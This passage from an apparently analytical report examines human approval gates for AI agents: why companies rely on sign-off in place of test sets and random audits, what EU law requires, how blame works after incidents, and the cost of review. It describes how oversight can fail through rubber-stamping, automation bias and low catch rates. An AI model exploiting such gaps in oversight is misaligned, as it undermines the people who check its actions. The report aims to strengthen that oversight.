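A company can often start approving actions on the day it installs an agent. Claude Code asked for permission by default, and products such as OpenAI's Operator have built-in confirmation steps. A test set takes longer to prepare, because the company has to build it from its own cases and somebody has to decide the right outcome for each.

Pan and colleagues found several reasons why this is difficult. Two of the teams they interviewed needed months to collect and label data because their fields had no suitable public examples. Another served clients who each had their own tools and local ways of speaking, so no standard test set would fit them all. A team automating insurance work learned about some errors only when they led to financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

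Seven of the 20 teams relied on expert review because of incomplete tests, while they built test sets of their own. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because it comes from the people who set up the oversight. It also suggests that some of them were using approval only until something better was ready. The researchers don't say how many of these teams finished their test sets.

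However, a useful test set can take less work to build than these examples suggest. Four of the five teams that had one made it from material they already held, such as logs, old test cases and support tickets. The invented support desk has thousands of past cases, and writing the tests for late kettle returns took two hours.

Auditing needs even less software. A short script can pick 300 random case numbers, and two people can record their grades in a spreadsheet. A lack of tools may explain why a company has no test set, but it is a poor excuse for never reading a random sample.

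### Operations staff see the errors, and engineers own the prompt

The people who find an agent's mistakes often can't correct the agent. An operations manager at the support desk can assign another gatekeeper but may have no access to the agent's prompt, and the engineer who can edit it may never see the gatekeepers' refusals.

The way companies account for agents can reinforce this split. The McKinsey guide *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) treats human oversight as a variable cost, which rises with the number of tasks the agent handles. Risk specialists and people from the business usually do this work. The guide treats the data scientists who maintain and improve the agent as a fixed cost. Corrections could get lost between the two groups if each has its own manager and budget, though McKinsey doesn't claim that they do.

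The invented kettle fix is a small example of this problem. It takes mostly reviewers' time, but also three hours of an engineer's. Each week it saves money by reducing mistaken refunds, which probably come out of the operations budget. Even if operations paid for the whole fix, it would save more than it spent within two weeks. But the engineering manager has to give up three hours for a saving in someone else's budget, and may reasonably put the team's own work first.

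Most prompt changes need a person's time. In Pan and colleagues' survey, people had written the prompts for 79% of deployed agents, sometimes with a model's help, and software had automatically tuned the prompts for only 9%. About 12% of agents had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, or very roughly 7,500 words. Interviewed teams said such prompts often grow as people add exceptions and policies. A support manager has good reason to hesitate before editing a prompt that long without an engineer.

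Organisations can avoid divided ownership. McKinsey recommends that a team drawn from several departments manage agents, and Anthropic's product designers already write tests and prompts for text they used to write themselves.

Even when ownership is clear, habit can keep organisations from going beyond approval. A gatekeeper who refuses the whole-order refund for two lamps has dealt with that customer and has another case waiting. Explaining the mistake takes longer, and any benefit comes weeks later. If the manager counts only closed cases, a gatekeeper who writes useful notes will look slower than one who doesn't. Similarly, a Claude Code user who clicks "don't ask again" ends the interruption without explaining why the prompt was unnecessary.

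The Airbnb pilot is good evidence that companies can change this habit, since its support staff recorded corrections every day without falling behind their colleagues. But the staff knew they were in a pilot, and might take less care in a permanent scheme, especially if they never heard what happened to their corrections.

### What European law requires

The law is an obvious reason to have a person check automated decisions before they take effect. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give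 their view and contest the decision.

A company can avoid falling under Article 22 by having a person approve each significant decision. At the invented support desk, a $20 refund is unlikely to count as significant, while closing an account that somebody depends on might. Approval helps only if the gatekeeper considers the case, so a company whose staff approve everything within seconds would have a weak argument that a person made the decision.

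The EU's AI Act focuses less on approval than its phrase "human oversight" may suggest. Its strictest oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. An action that counts as high-risk at the support desk does not put an agent in that category, and an agent that only refunds lamps would normally fall outside it.

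For systems in this category, *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires the company that develops the system (the provider) to make oversight possible. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. None of this requires a person to approve every decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

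The Act also requires monitoring after release. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must:

- assign competent people to oversee it;
- monitor how it operates;
- keep its logs for at least six months;
- report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* page connects this monitoring to Article 72, which requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. A deployer that only approved decisions and never looked at the results would probably fall short of its duties. But the Act sets no minimum random sample or catch rate, so a company might claim to meet these duties with a dashboard that nobody studies closely.

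The EU AI Act's main duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act can therefore explain the approval gates that companies set up in 2025 only if those companies were preparing early.

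Developers don't seem to regard the law as their main difficulty either. When Pan and colleagues asked them to rank the challenges of building agents, 38% ranked technical performance first, 17% compliance and user trust, and 3% transparency and governance. Only 29 people answered, and a company's lawyers might have answered differently. The question also asked about difficulties, not reasons for using approval.

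A more convincing version of the legal explanation is that a signature is the easiest way to satisfy a duty to involve a person. Cigna could easily produce signatures from its 1.2-second reviews, but it would have needed an audit to show that the doctors had found the errors.

The AI Act could have a similar weakness. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and setting cause people to over-rely on it. They also see difficulties in enforcing a requirement that people remain aware of automation bias. Even a gatekeeper who is aware of the bias may have too little time to read the order.

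### Blame and the response to incidents

After something goes wrong, a manager can announce a sign-off rule the same day. Finding the cause and testing a fix take longer and give the manager less to show in the meantime.

Amazon is a disputed example. In March 2026 its shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the Financial Times's report of an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. According to that report, senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level colleagues.

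Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that CNBC obtained internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. That could mean a sign-off rule or something else, so the reports don't establish that Amazon adopted one.

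The evidence from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is firmer. The Stack reports that AWS said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after an earlier disruption to one of its services. AWS denied that an AI agent had caused the disruption, and it did not explain who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents.

If Amazon's account of the shopping-site incident is right, a sign-off rule might not have prevented it. A senior engineer would have stopped the change only if they had noticed that the advice was out of date. Correcting the wiki would help everyone who relied on it, as well as the AI tool. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance, which is closer to a teacher's response than a gatekeeper's.

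Still, a quick sign-off rule can be sensible while nobody knows the cause of a problem, just as it is after a bad audit to require approval for an agent's actions again. A temporary rule can easily become permanent, so the company should give it an end date or a test that the system must pass before the rule is lifted.

Approval also gives an organisation a named person to hold responsible. Amazon described the wiki incident as a "user error" by an engineering team, even though the mistaken advice came from an AI tool. Much like a gatekeeper, the engineer had to decide whether to trust a machine's proposal. Amazon also blamed its own systems for letting the error have a wider impact than it should have.

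Holding someone responsible can make them more careful if they have the time and authority to do the job well. Otherwise, the company gets someone to blame but little protection from errors. Having someone to blame may even discourage companies from testing gatekeepers with planted errors, because a test showing that they catch only 13.6% would make it harder to blame one of them for missing the next error. This motive is plausible, but this report has no direct evidence that companies avoid such tests because of it.

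Organisations may settle on approval more often because it reassures them than because they want to shift blame. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the researcher Johannes Walter says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". A manager who believes this has no reason to pay for an audit, because the gatekeeper seems to have solved the problem already.

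### When approval is the right choice

Approval is the only role that can stop a particular harmful action before it happens, which matters most when the action is irreversible. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense if the reviewers read more carefully than the company's testers did.

Approval also suits small volumes. Suppose a smaller company has an agent that proposes 20 high-risk actions a week, with the same costs and error rate as the invented support desk. Reviewing them all takes an hour and costs $60 a week, including the cost of delay. A gatekeeper who catches 60% of errors would prevent an average of $240 in losses a week. Even if every proposal were correct, the company would need 12 weeks to collect the 240 required to show an error rate below 1.25%, so it can't learn much from a weekly sample.

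Approval also suits new systems, because the company has no record of their errors yet. Early reviews also supply the first corrections, as long as the gatekeepers write down their reasons. Pan and colleagues found that teams often released agents to their own employees first, so errors did less harm and experts were close by. Some teams avoided the need for approval by letting the agent read information but not change anything.

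Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may remain a deliberate part of the design even after agents become more reliable. That seems reasonable for irreversible actions, but it doesn't justify a company approving the same actions indefinitely without checking whether approval still catches any problems.

### What approval costs

Human review can cost far more than the AI model it supervises. McKinsey estimates that oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI customer service agent in banking, while tokens, the units of text by which companies pay for a model, make up 20 to 25%. Halving review would therefore cut variable costs by about 36%, while halving the token bill would cut them by about 11%.

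The figure covers every kind of oversight, so it's unclear how much of it is approval. In customer onboarding, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of the agent's runs, but doesn't separate checks made before an action from those made after it. McKinsey also gives little detail about its calculations, and it earns money by advising companies on such projects.

Another of its examples gives a rough idea of the cost per review. Onboarding 2,500 customers a year with an agent costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling that number adds about $5,000, or $2 for each extra customer. If oversight took the same share of that $2, it would cost about $1.45 per customer. Experts review 10 to 20% of cases, so each review would cost roughly $7 to $15. An approval at the invented support desk costs only $3, so the support desk example may understate what approval costs in a bank.

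Human review takes up a large share of the variable cost partly because the model is cheap, so a large share does not mean that oversight is unaffordable. In an illustrative case, McKinsey estimates that the full cost of onboarding a bank customer could fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30, with several teams still providing oversight.

The cost of approval also rises with volume, unlike the cost of most fixes. If the number of high-risk actions at the support desk doubled, the cost of the gatekeeper's time would rise from $800 to $1,600 a week. Correcting the returns policy would still cost about $880, however many customers wanted to return kettles. McKinsey similarly advises companies to redesign work so that fewer cases need review, rather than focus on token prices.

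Time spent on approval leaves less time for looking at other cases. At the support desk, about 830 wrong kettle refunds would go out over 13 weeks without reaching the gatekeeper. The better version of the fix would save about $8,000 in that time, but a company that relied only on approval would have no routine way of discovering that it needed a fix.

### Four questions for an organisation

A manager can find out fairly quickly whether an organisation relies on approval alone by asking for a specific date, number, name or example:

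1. **When did a gatekeeper last refuse an action, and why?** At the support desk, a good gatekeeper refuses about 12 proposals a week, so a month without any refusals would need an explanation.
2. **What is the catch rate?** Even a poor gatekeeper refuses a few proposals a week, so a recent refusal proves little. If nobody knows the rate, the company can measure it with planted errors.
3. **Who read a random sample of completed cases last month?** The answer should include the number of cases and the error rate. Complaints and flagged cases don't count.
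4. **Which correction last changed the prompt, and which test covers it?** A change to a document, a tool or the model also counts. If the operations manager and the engineer give different answers, corrections are probably getting lost between them.
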